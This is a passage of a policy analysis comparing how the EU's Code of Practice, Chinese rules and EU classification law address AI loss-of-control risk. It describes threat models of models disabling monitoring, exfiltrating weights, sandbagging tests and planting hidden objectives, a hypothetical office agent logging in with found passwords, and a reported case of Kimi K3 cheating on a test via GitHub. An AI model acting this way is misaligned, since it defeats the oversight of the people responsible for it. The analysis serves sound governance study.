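Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Nine of them worked on the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. They spent nine months on it and revised it after comments from companies, civil society and other experts. In a joint statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

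The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Anthropic but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and that some measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He had a point about some of them. For example, Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators, whom the Code usually requires. Article 55 still applies to Meta, however. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed loss of control among the risks that all providers of the most advanced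 models must address, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission judges the methods of companies that have not signed, so it is somewhat less voluntary in practice than it looks.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

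*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". As in the UN panel's definition, the loss need not be permanent. The possible causes it lists include deception, power-seeking, a model's reasoning about itself, its ability to copy or improve itself, resistance to changes in its goals, and misalignment with what people intend or value. Another is a model creating or improving other AI on its own.

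Signatories must assess three other risks, whatever their models are for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

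The definitions of these three all begin with "risks from enabling", a phrase that fits harm done by someone using the model. The definition of loss of control doesn't mention a user.

The list changed during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, contained six risks, the present four plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated risks that companies always had to assess from risks they only had to consider, and put loss of oversight in the first group. By the third draft, in March 2025, the risks that companies always had to assess were the present four. Automated AI research remains in the Code as a possible cause of loss of control. Discrimination is now only one of many examples that companies draw on when they look for further systemic risks, and a company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk from discrimination. The Code nearly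 reverses the priorities of the AI Act's early critics, who worried mostly about discrimination and hardly at all about loss of control.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

An appendix to the chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its *affordances*, meaning what its circumstances allow it to do.

| Source | Entries most relevant to loss of control | Some other entries |
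|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including knowing when someone is testing it; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; using tools | Cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion, control of physical systems |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent or values; using capabilities harmfully; lawlessness; goal-pursuing, harmful resistance to goal modification or power-seeking; colluding or conflicting with other AI | Hallucination, discriminatory bias, unreliability |
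| Affordances and context | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems; level of human oversight; weak security; interactions with other AI | Number of users, release strategy, ease of removing guardrails |

The drafters put "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking", "colluding" and "hallucinate" in quotation marks, but not resistance to goal modification, misalignment or lawlessness. They also left the quotation marks off power-seeking shortly afterwards, in the definition of loss of control. They may have wanted to flag words that normally describe people, but their punctuation is too inconsistent to be good evidence of what they thought a model is.

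"Lawlessness" is probably the most useful entry for the office agent. It means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. A bookkeeper who used a supplier's password to grant the firm a discount would be breaking the law, so a developer can test whether its model does the same without establishing that the model intended anything.

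### From the first notice to the tests

Suppose the developer of the model behind the office agent has signed the Code and is training a successor. On 1 March it notifies the Commission that the new model will pass the compute threshold, and it plans to release the model on 1 September.

By 29 March, four weeks after the notice, the developer must have approved a *Safety and Security Framework*, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. The developer must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days. The framework must set out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and the developer's estimate of when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also explain who in the company is responsible. One way to meet this requirement is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The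 European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

The framework must also specify *trigger points* for quick tests, starting during development. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, illustrates these in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. The draft's trigger points include each doubling of effective training compute, and the moments before the developer gives the model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. A signatory that adopted them would be testing the model months before release.

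The developer then identifies the risks. Loss of control is automatically among them, but the developer must still write scenarios of how it might happen. METR suggests several, such as a model that deliberately does badly in tests to hide what it can do, or one that breaks into computing clusters to gain more capacity. For the new model, the developer might add a scenario in which thousands of office agents start using passwords they find in old emails.

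The developer must then finish the full evaluations before release. These must use methods that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do and reduce the risk that it deceives them. They should have enough time, which Samwald and colleagues suggest means at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. These requirements address the problem that models increasingly recognise tests, but they mostly set a goal that nobody yet has a reliable method for achieving.

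Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies to any risk on which the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no more than negligibly higher than the reference model's, and there must be no known differences between the two, including in propensities, that could materially increase the risk. Because only known differences count, a dangerous tendency that the developer had not noticed would not rule out this exception.

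### How a company writes a loss-of-control tier

The developer compares the results with its risk tiers. For each of the four compulsory risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer may also consider propensities.

METR's example has two tiers for loss of control. The first covers AI research. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on machine-learning projects that take human experts at least 40 hours, or by more than doubling the speed of the company's researchers. The concern is that such a model could improve AI faster than people can oversee the results.

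The second tier is for models that could sabotage the company. Such a model might disable monitoring, help move its own weights outside the company, plant hidden objectives in its successors or keep rogue copies running on internal computers. METR counts a model as having reached this tier if, among other possibilities, it succeeds 80% of the time at complex software tasks that take people more than eight hours. A new design that makes its reasoning hard to monitor would also put it in this tier. Both tiers depend mainly on ability, so a model can reach the second without having sabotaged anything.

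Before using such a model internally, METR's imaginary developer would give its agents only the permissions they need, monitor their reasoning automatically and require human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It would regularly search its code for sabotage and test whether an AI could get round these measures. It would announce that a model had reached the tier even if it never released the model. METR does not claim its example is state of the art or makes the risks acceptable, and would not necessarily recommend the same approach if there were no regulation.

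Suppose that on 1 July the new model completes 24-hour research projects half the time. It has not reached the 40-hour tier, but the Code also requires a *safety margin* to allow for later improvements, flawed tests and safeguards that fail. If the developer sets the margin at a factor of two, it has to treat the tier as starting at 20 hours, which the model has already passed. The pace of improvement could justify a margin this large. If the length of project that models can complete doubles every six months, further training would take this one past 40 hours in about four and a half months, by mid-November, less than three months after release.

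### The decision to proceed

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. Reaching a tier does not automatically make them unacceptable, because the signatory can add the safeguards planned for that tier and assess the model again. If that is not enough, it must withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market. These remedies come from product law, and all concern what the signatory supplies to others. For a model that only the signatory uses, the Code has the general rule against proceeding but no specific steps for stopping it. The Code's definition of loss of control refers to shutting down a model, but its examples of safety mitigations do not include a shutdown mechanism.

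Those examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and limiting access to a few users at first. The last example covers emerging techniques, such as defences against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations".

The security rules address this danger more directly by treating AI models as possible *insider threats*, a category that also includes disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must confine a model to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, or use an equally effective method to reduce the risk that it steals its own weights. This rule does not apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. Its stated aim is also narrow, since an agent can attack another company without moving its own weights.

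### The model report and later monitoring

The developer must give the AI Office its *Model Report* by 1 September. The office can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the developer cannot submit only reassuring examples.

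The Model Report is very similar to the safety case that a manufacturer of driverless cars has to prepare. But an assessor has to accept the safety case before the car goes on sale, while the AI Office does not have to approve a model before release.

After release, the developer must monitor how the model behaves and give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model is still among the developer's most capable, the developer must generally update the Model Report every six months.

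The AI Office explains its expectations in meetings with signatories. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at a meeting in July 2026, the office said data on how people use a model can be part of monitoring. It also said companies could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such clauses typically let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor's model already poses the same risk.

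### Reporting deadlines

If a model causes or contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Result | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| Someone's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

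The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Suppose the company learns on 3 November that office agents have broken into several suppliers' systems and stolen customer data. It must report by 8 November and send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

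This is stricter than California's SB 53, which generally allows 15 days and would probably not cover this breach. However, the Code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death or serious damage to property. A company could argue that a break-in with no such result was never a serious incident, even though the Code sets a deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The Commission could reasonably reply that this deadline would add little if it covered only breaches that were already reportable for another reason.

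The Code also defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but a company may have to reassess the risks and update its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office could therefore learn of a model's failed attempt to escape, which the Act alone does not clearly require anyone to report.

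### Do companies have too much discretion?

The Code's most obvious weakness is that companies write their own risk tiers and then decide whether their models are acceptable. GovAI, a research organisation, finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare. The same is probably true of loss of control, where there is even less agreement on what to measure.

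METR's example shows how changing one number can delay safeguards. In August 2025 its AI research tier began at eight-hour projects. By November it began at 40-hour projects and required stronger security. If the length of the projects that models can complete doubles every six months, that change would postpone the tier's safeguards by about 14 months. METR is not a developer and had nothing to gain, and a company might have a good reason for such a change, since the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. But for cyberattacks METR kept the eight-hour tier and added a 40-hour one above it, so the earlier safeguards would remain. The AI Office should insist that companies add a higher tier in this way instead of raising the threshold of an existing one.

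Defenders of the Code can reply that any numerical threshold fixed in 2025 would soon have been out of date. Companies must also justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can enforce Article 55 if it finds the justification inadequate. These are good reasons not to write thresholds into law, but without them the office has no agreed standard for deciding whether a tier is too lenient.

Making propensities optional in the tiers is easier to defend. A model may hide a bad tendency during tests, so it is safer to require safeguards as soon as the model can cause the harm. This means two equally capable models can be in the same tier even if one breaks rules far more often, which seems wrong. A problem also arises when a developer argues that a model above the tier is acceptable because it behaves well, since that argument depends on the least reliable tests.

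### Unforeseen behaviour and evasion of safeguards

Faroldi's objection to the AI Act, that nobody can list in advance what an agent with open-ended tasks might do, also applies to the Code's risk scenarios. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring open-ended tests, safety margins and reassessment when a model gains new tools or causes an incident. These measures should help a company learn from small or reversible surprises. They protect much less against a serious first failure during training, because the full assessment may not have happened by then.

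Another criticism is that the most familiar safeguards are designed to prevent misuse. A filter can block instructions for making a nerve agent because the text itself is dangerous. When the office agent logs in to a billing system, its output is an ordinary username and password, and the login is harmful because the agent lacks permission. Training a model to refuse bad requests also does little here, because nobody made such a request.

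The Code goes beyond filters. Evaluations must check whether anyone or anything has circumvented, disabled or subverted the safeguards, to the extent that the developer relies on them, and the sandbox rule applies to the model itself. But limited permissions, the control that would most likely have stopped the office agent, appear in METR's example and not among the Code's safety mitigations. A signatory could reasonably conclude that "appropriate" safeguards include limited permissions, and the AI Office could say so in guidance without rewriting the Code.

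The Code's strictness will therefore depend heavily on the people who read the frameworks and reports. Its drafters asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, pay well enough to attract leading experts and review the chapter about every two years. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Four weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, including questions about outside evaluation and monitoring (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

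## China's service rules and the risk of uncontrollable AI

China has no general law on AI. Most of its binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and deal with what AI services show or tell their users. A company's duties usually depend on whether it offers a service to the public and whether that service could influence public opinion, whereas the EU's safety duties for the most advanced models depend on what a model can do. Since 2024, Chinese official documents have also warned that AI might escape human control, in blunter language than anything in the EU's AI Act, but they are not binding.

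### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The first set of rules took effect in March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content, and those that assign orders to delivery drivers. Among other things, providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations. A second set, which took effect in January 2023, covers synthetic text, images, voices and video. Providers must label material that could mislead people and check their users' real identities.

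Both sets of rules place extra duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means services people could use to spread views or organise. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, including a description of what it does and a self-assessment. Fines under the 2022 rules are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so companies mainly fear suspension.

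The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC issued with six other government bodies, have applied since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", which AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* describes as shorthand for the Party's desire for ideological control. If a service generates illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the regulator. If users break the law with the service, the provider must restrict or suspend their access. Foreign companies must also comply. In July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple had registered its AI features for use in China.

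The measures make providers responsible for generated content as if they had produced it themselves, whether or not a user asked for it. Chinese law therefore already makes companies responsible for model behaviour that nobody wanted, if it consists of words, pictures or sound.

### What the security assessment tests

The technical committee TC260, which writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, published requirements for these assessments in February 2024. Regulators use the requirements when deciding on filings, so companies treat them as compulsory even though they are not law. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed a filing.

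A provider must compile at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to leaks of trade secrets. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

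This is more specific than anything the EU has published on human oversight. It suits a chatbot well but would reveal very little about the office agent. A tendency that appears once in 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of showing up in a sample of 1,000, and the service would still pass if it did. More importantly, the questions test whether an answer is acceptable as text, so, like an output filter, they would miss an unauthorised login.

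A sentence on long-term risks in the same document advises providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but the document includes no test for any of these abilities.

### Development outside the rules

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The CAC's draft of April 2023 had covered research and development as well as use, and had no such exclusion. Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds the office agent and its underlying model:

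| What the company does | Do the 2023 measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to anyone in China | Yes, normally with a filing and a security assessment |
| Sells the office agent only to other firms, for internal tasks | Probably not, though "the public" has no precise definition |
| Has its own staff use the agent | No |
| Offers the agent only to customers abroad | No |
| Trains a successor and tests its hacking skills | No |

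The last row matters most for loss of control. The Chinese exclusion has no exception for very capable models. The EU's research exemption raises a similar problem, but its limits are disputed. If the agent broke into another company's systems during testing, the police could investigate under cybersecurity and criminal law, but no AI regulator would have been required to look at the test beforehand.

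Rules on research ethics partly fill the gap. Since December 2023, Chinese universities and companies have needed an ethics review for certain sensitive research, with a second review by outside experts for projects on a special list. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. These reviews apply before release and are probably the closest that binding Chinese rules come to regulating the development of autonomous AI. An AI that steers a surgical robot would qualify, but an agent for office tasks probably would not, because it isn't intended for a dangerous setting.

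### How uncontrollable AI entered the 2024 framework

Chinese officials called for human control of AI in ethical norms from 2021 and in the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, though neither document explained how people might lose that control. But the last of the 26 risks listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

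TC260 put the risk of uncontrollable AI among the ethical risks, next to discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. A table at the end of the framework matches every risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. That would not help if a model copied itself out of a software company's laboratory, because the laboratory isn't in a key sector.

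The framework also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, for a self-driving car or medical system that fails because of improper use or an attack. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a thing no longer operating according to rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to direct it. A broken lift fits the first description, but AI safety researchers use "loss of control" only when the second applies as well.

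Some of TC260's more general recommendations are more useful than its direct answer to the risk, though none were binding. It said providers should not let a system offer services beyond its "preset scope", which would have ruled out the office agent's login. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to manual methods. The committee also wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, and to require them to be secure throughout their life, including during research and testing. This would have closed most of the gap in the 2023 measures, because a laboratory model could pass the threshold without having any outside users.

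### Version 2.0

A year later, in September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the preface attributes the revision to progress in AI "beyond expectation". The passage on losing control now begins with the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which AI might start "vying with humanity for control".

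The recommendations changed more than the warning did. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the new version of the framework proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should have a control system at critical stages and keep the final decision. These measures make sense for a service that runs on its provider's own servers, but not for published models. Sheehan and Singer find the framework's answer to the risks of open models unsatisfying because it only asks for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

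Version 2.0 also grades risks on a five-step scale from low to extremely serious. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China, lists three grading factors: where people apply the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. An unreleased research model would score very high on intelligence and very low on breadth of use, and might have no application at all. The detailed standard will have to specify how to combine these factors, and that choice will determine whether the scale works for loss of control.

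The framework is still not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading.

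### Red lines from a state-backed laboratory

The most detailed Chinese work on loss of control comes from researchers. In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. The framework has no legal force. It is structured much like the EU's Code of Practice and includes loss of control as a risk category alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks.

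The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it means suspending deployment, development or both. The developer judges where a model stands by considering the environment it runs in, the source of the threat and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. For loss of control, the source of the threat can be the model itself.

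The laboratory also tested models in seven areas, four of which directly concern loss of control: uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models crossed it. These results are for models from 2025, so they offer little reassurance about the models Chinese companies sell now.

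A developer that followed this framework would have to stop training a model that crossed a red line, even if it never planned to sell the model. The CAC has no comparable rule. A laboratory can publish such thresholds quickly because it doesn't need to enforce them, and companies were free to ignore these.

### Companions and agents in 2026

China's newest binding rules cover AI that imitates human personalities. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and respond to worries about emotional dependence. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when a user talked of suicide. It also proposed security assessments for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The duty to bring in a human is a form of human oversight, with a clearer trigger than Article 14 of the AI Act provides,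 but it protects a vulnerable user in a conversation and does not provide a way to stop a system that resists instructions.

ByteDance and Alibaba announced that Doubao and Qwen would close their personalised "agents" on the day the rules took effect. An observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) attributed the closures to both compliance and weak commercial prospects. The products were mostly customised chat characters, so their closure has little to do with AI agents that carry out long tasks using tools.

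The CAC and two economic ministries issued guidelines on agents of that kind in May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists safety and controllability among the basic principles, along with innovation and practical use. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety are to face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls. Users should be able to see what an agent does and keep the final decision. Low-risk sectors, presumably including office work, are to regulate themselves.

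The document that City News Service calls "rules" is a set of guidelines. Guidelines of this type are instructions to other authorities, and companies will have binding duties only once those authorities write the standards. The guidelines also set a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, which leaves little time to work out how to control the agents.

The authorities have moved fastest on identifying agents. In June, Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* on a national standard for connecting agents, which includes a unified identity system. If a supplier finds that an agent has entered its billing system, the agent's identity could show who runs it. That helps with liability and investigation, but an agent evading control could act through a stolen human account, as the office agent did.

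Industry pacts cover some of the remaining issues. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) describes a July pact on personal information. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a convention with eight commitments, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The organisations promise to improve internal oversight of autonomous systems, defend against malicious attacks and speed up deployment. None of the eight commitments specifically addresses an agent that acts against its instructions.

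| Document | Legal force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms and synthetic media, 2022 and 2023 | Binding | None |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | None |
| TC260's security requirements, 2024 | Not law, but regulators use them for filings | One cautionary sentence |
| Safety frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | Not binding | A named risk, with emergency controls as the main remedy |
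| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Thresholds, tests and a halt at the red line |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Policy guidance, with binding standards to follow | A principle of controllability |
| Measures on human-like services, July 2026 | Binding | Not their subject |

### The Moonshot test

In August 2026, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a claim by Frontier Security, an American start-up, that the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI, had broken out of a cyber-testing environment and found the answers to its test on the code-sharing site GitHub. Frontier Security argued that this was potentially more harmful than OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face because anyone can download Kimi K3.

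The escape turned out to be much less dramatic. AI Under Heaven explains that Frontier Security had built its test environment from a template by Britain's AI Security Institute, whose sample list of permitted websites included GitHub. The institute had warned users not to allow any internet access. On 8 August, two days after its announcement, Frontier Security acknowledged that it had left GitHub on the list. The model did cheat, which is useful evidence about its propensities, but it didn't have to get past any barrier and did not attack the site.

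The Chinese government does not seem to have commented publicly on the test. Its best-known statement about Moonshot came two weeks earlier, when an American official accused the company of copying a model from Anthropic. A foreign ministry spokesman replied that Chinese AI came from "self-reliance" and objected to politicising technology (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). In September a journalist asked the ministry about American executives' calls to slow down AI and about the risk of AI-made biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, began by saying that China had noted the remarks (Guancha, 2026, *事关AI风险，中方再回应*).

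Little can be inferred from the silence about the test, since the incident was minor and the tester had partly caused it. Chinese AI rules would not have applied anyway, because an American company was running a downloaded model on its own machines, not providing a service to the public in China. The rules would also not apply if a foreign tester running a Chinese open model in the same way found something far worse.

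### The four questions

The binding rules regulate services, and most of their duties begin when a provider offers one to the public in China. The ethics reviews start earlier, but only for selected research. The risk analysis covers both what users do and what the model generates without being asked, which is more than rules treating AI purely as a tool would need to cover. However, it covers content, not actions, so an agent would break the content rules by insulting the government in an email but might not break them by quietly copying itself to another server.

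The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have a public AI service suspended, and companies will comply quickly because their business depends on it. No British minister or Californian official has comparable power over AI developers. But the CAC's power applies to services, so it does not automatically extend to a model running in a laboratory, and no binding rule requires a shutdown method that the model cannot disable. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework are the right idea, and making them compulsory for agents with broad permissions would be a modest change.

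### Fear of AI, or control of services?

Some observers think the official concern about uncontrollable AI is sincere. The best evidence is that TC260 strengthened its treatment of the risk within a year and proposed specific countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience was domestic, because the CAC released version 2.0 of the framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations meetings a week later. However, the CAC did publish an English translation, and the official announcement, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces, also mentions multilateral cooperation. Influential experts have written about the subject too. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control,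 and Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote of risks to human survival.

On the other reading, talk of control is mainly about extending the state's hold over content and services. Sheehan and Singer themselves say that controlling politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. The filings, question banks and real-name checks fit this reading, and digital identities for agents would let the authorities trace more online activity. TC260's frameworks list threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" alongside self-replicating AI. The Chinese word for "controllable" is also ambiguous, since Chinese technology policy has long used it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

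The second reading is accurate about the binding law but does not explain the frameworks well. The CAC already had all the powers it needed over chatbots' political answers, so it did not need to invent a danger of AI seizing control to get them. Self-replication tests at a state-backed laboratory do not help with censorship either. The two motives can also coincide because, as Sheehan and Singer note, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. Concern about loss of control therefore seems real among the experts who advise the government, but the government has not yet been willing to restrict developers because of it. Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

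The standard on grading risks should be better evidence than any speech of whether China's rules will address loss of control. If the standard places a highly capable model in a high tier before the model has any users, and regulators attach duties to that tier, Chinese rules will for the first time cover the laboratories where a loss of control is most likely to begin. If the grade depends mostly on how many people use a service, the rules will still be based on public influence, and the warning about AI seizing control will have no practical effect on AI developers.

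## AI agents as products: classification and liability

China's May 2026 guidelines specifically address AI agents, but the EU's AI Act does not mention them, so providers have to fit their agents into categories written for AI in general. Their duties under the Act depend mostly on what they say the agent is for, and much less on how much damage it could do. Under the EU's new product liability law, which applies from December 2026, a maker can owe compensation for a product's unexpected behaviour whatever purpose the maker declared, but only to some of the people who might be harmed.

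### Classifying the office agent

Take the office agent in its original form, which can read mail, buy goods and run code.

The agent is an AI system under the Act because it operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that affect its surroundings. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing definitions of systems and models cover agents. The agent's provider has the duties that apply to systems, which are separate from the duties of the model's developer. Unless the agent is high-risk, the provider's main duties are to tell people they are dealing with an AI and to avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation.

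The next step is to establish the intended purpose. The provider of a broadly useful system can keep it out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exclusion must be clear and consistent across the instructions, contracts, usage policy and advertising. If the terms of service rule out recruitment but a sales video shows the agent ranking CVs, the agent is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this approach because it was previously unsettled whether authorities could look beyond the provider's description. The guidelines are not binding, however.

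If the provider has properly excluded those uses, none of the agent's three abilities makes it high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares nine types of agent that mostly share the same architecture. An agent that screens job applicants must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. An agent that pays invoices is usually not high-risk either, unless it assesses creditworthiness. The office agent, which has a payment card and can run code, can therefore have fewer duties than a program that only scores CVs.

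The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement does not affect classification, so a hiring agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves each rejection. Dividing the work among several small agents does not avoid high-risk status either, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, because the guidelines treat components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one system.

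Some uses of AI will remain hard to classify. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses. The study predates the final Act, but similar doubts persist about, for example, whether on-the-job training by an agent counts as vocational training, a listed use.

### Who is the provider after a customer adds tools?

Customers can change what an agent does far more than they can change what a bench saw does. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

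| What the customer does | Who has the provider's duties afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Connects the office agent to its accounting software | The original provider |
| Gives the office agent administrator rights on every server | The original provider, with no new duties |
| Uses the office agent to rank job applicants, against the instructions | The customer, and the agent is now high-risk |
| Sells a recruitment agent under its own brand | The customer |
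| Gives a recruitment agent a new tool that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance | The customer |

The second row matters most for loss of control. Administrator rights would let the agent do enormous damage, but its classification stays the same because the customer has not moved it into a listed use (assuming the servers do not run critical infrastructure).

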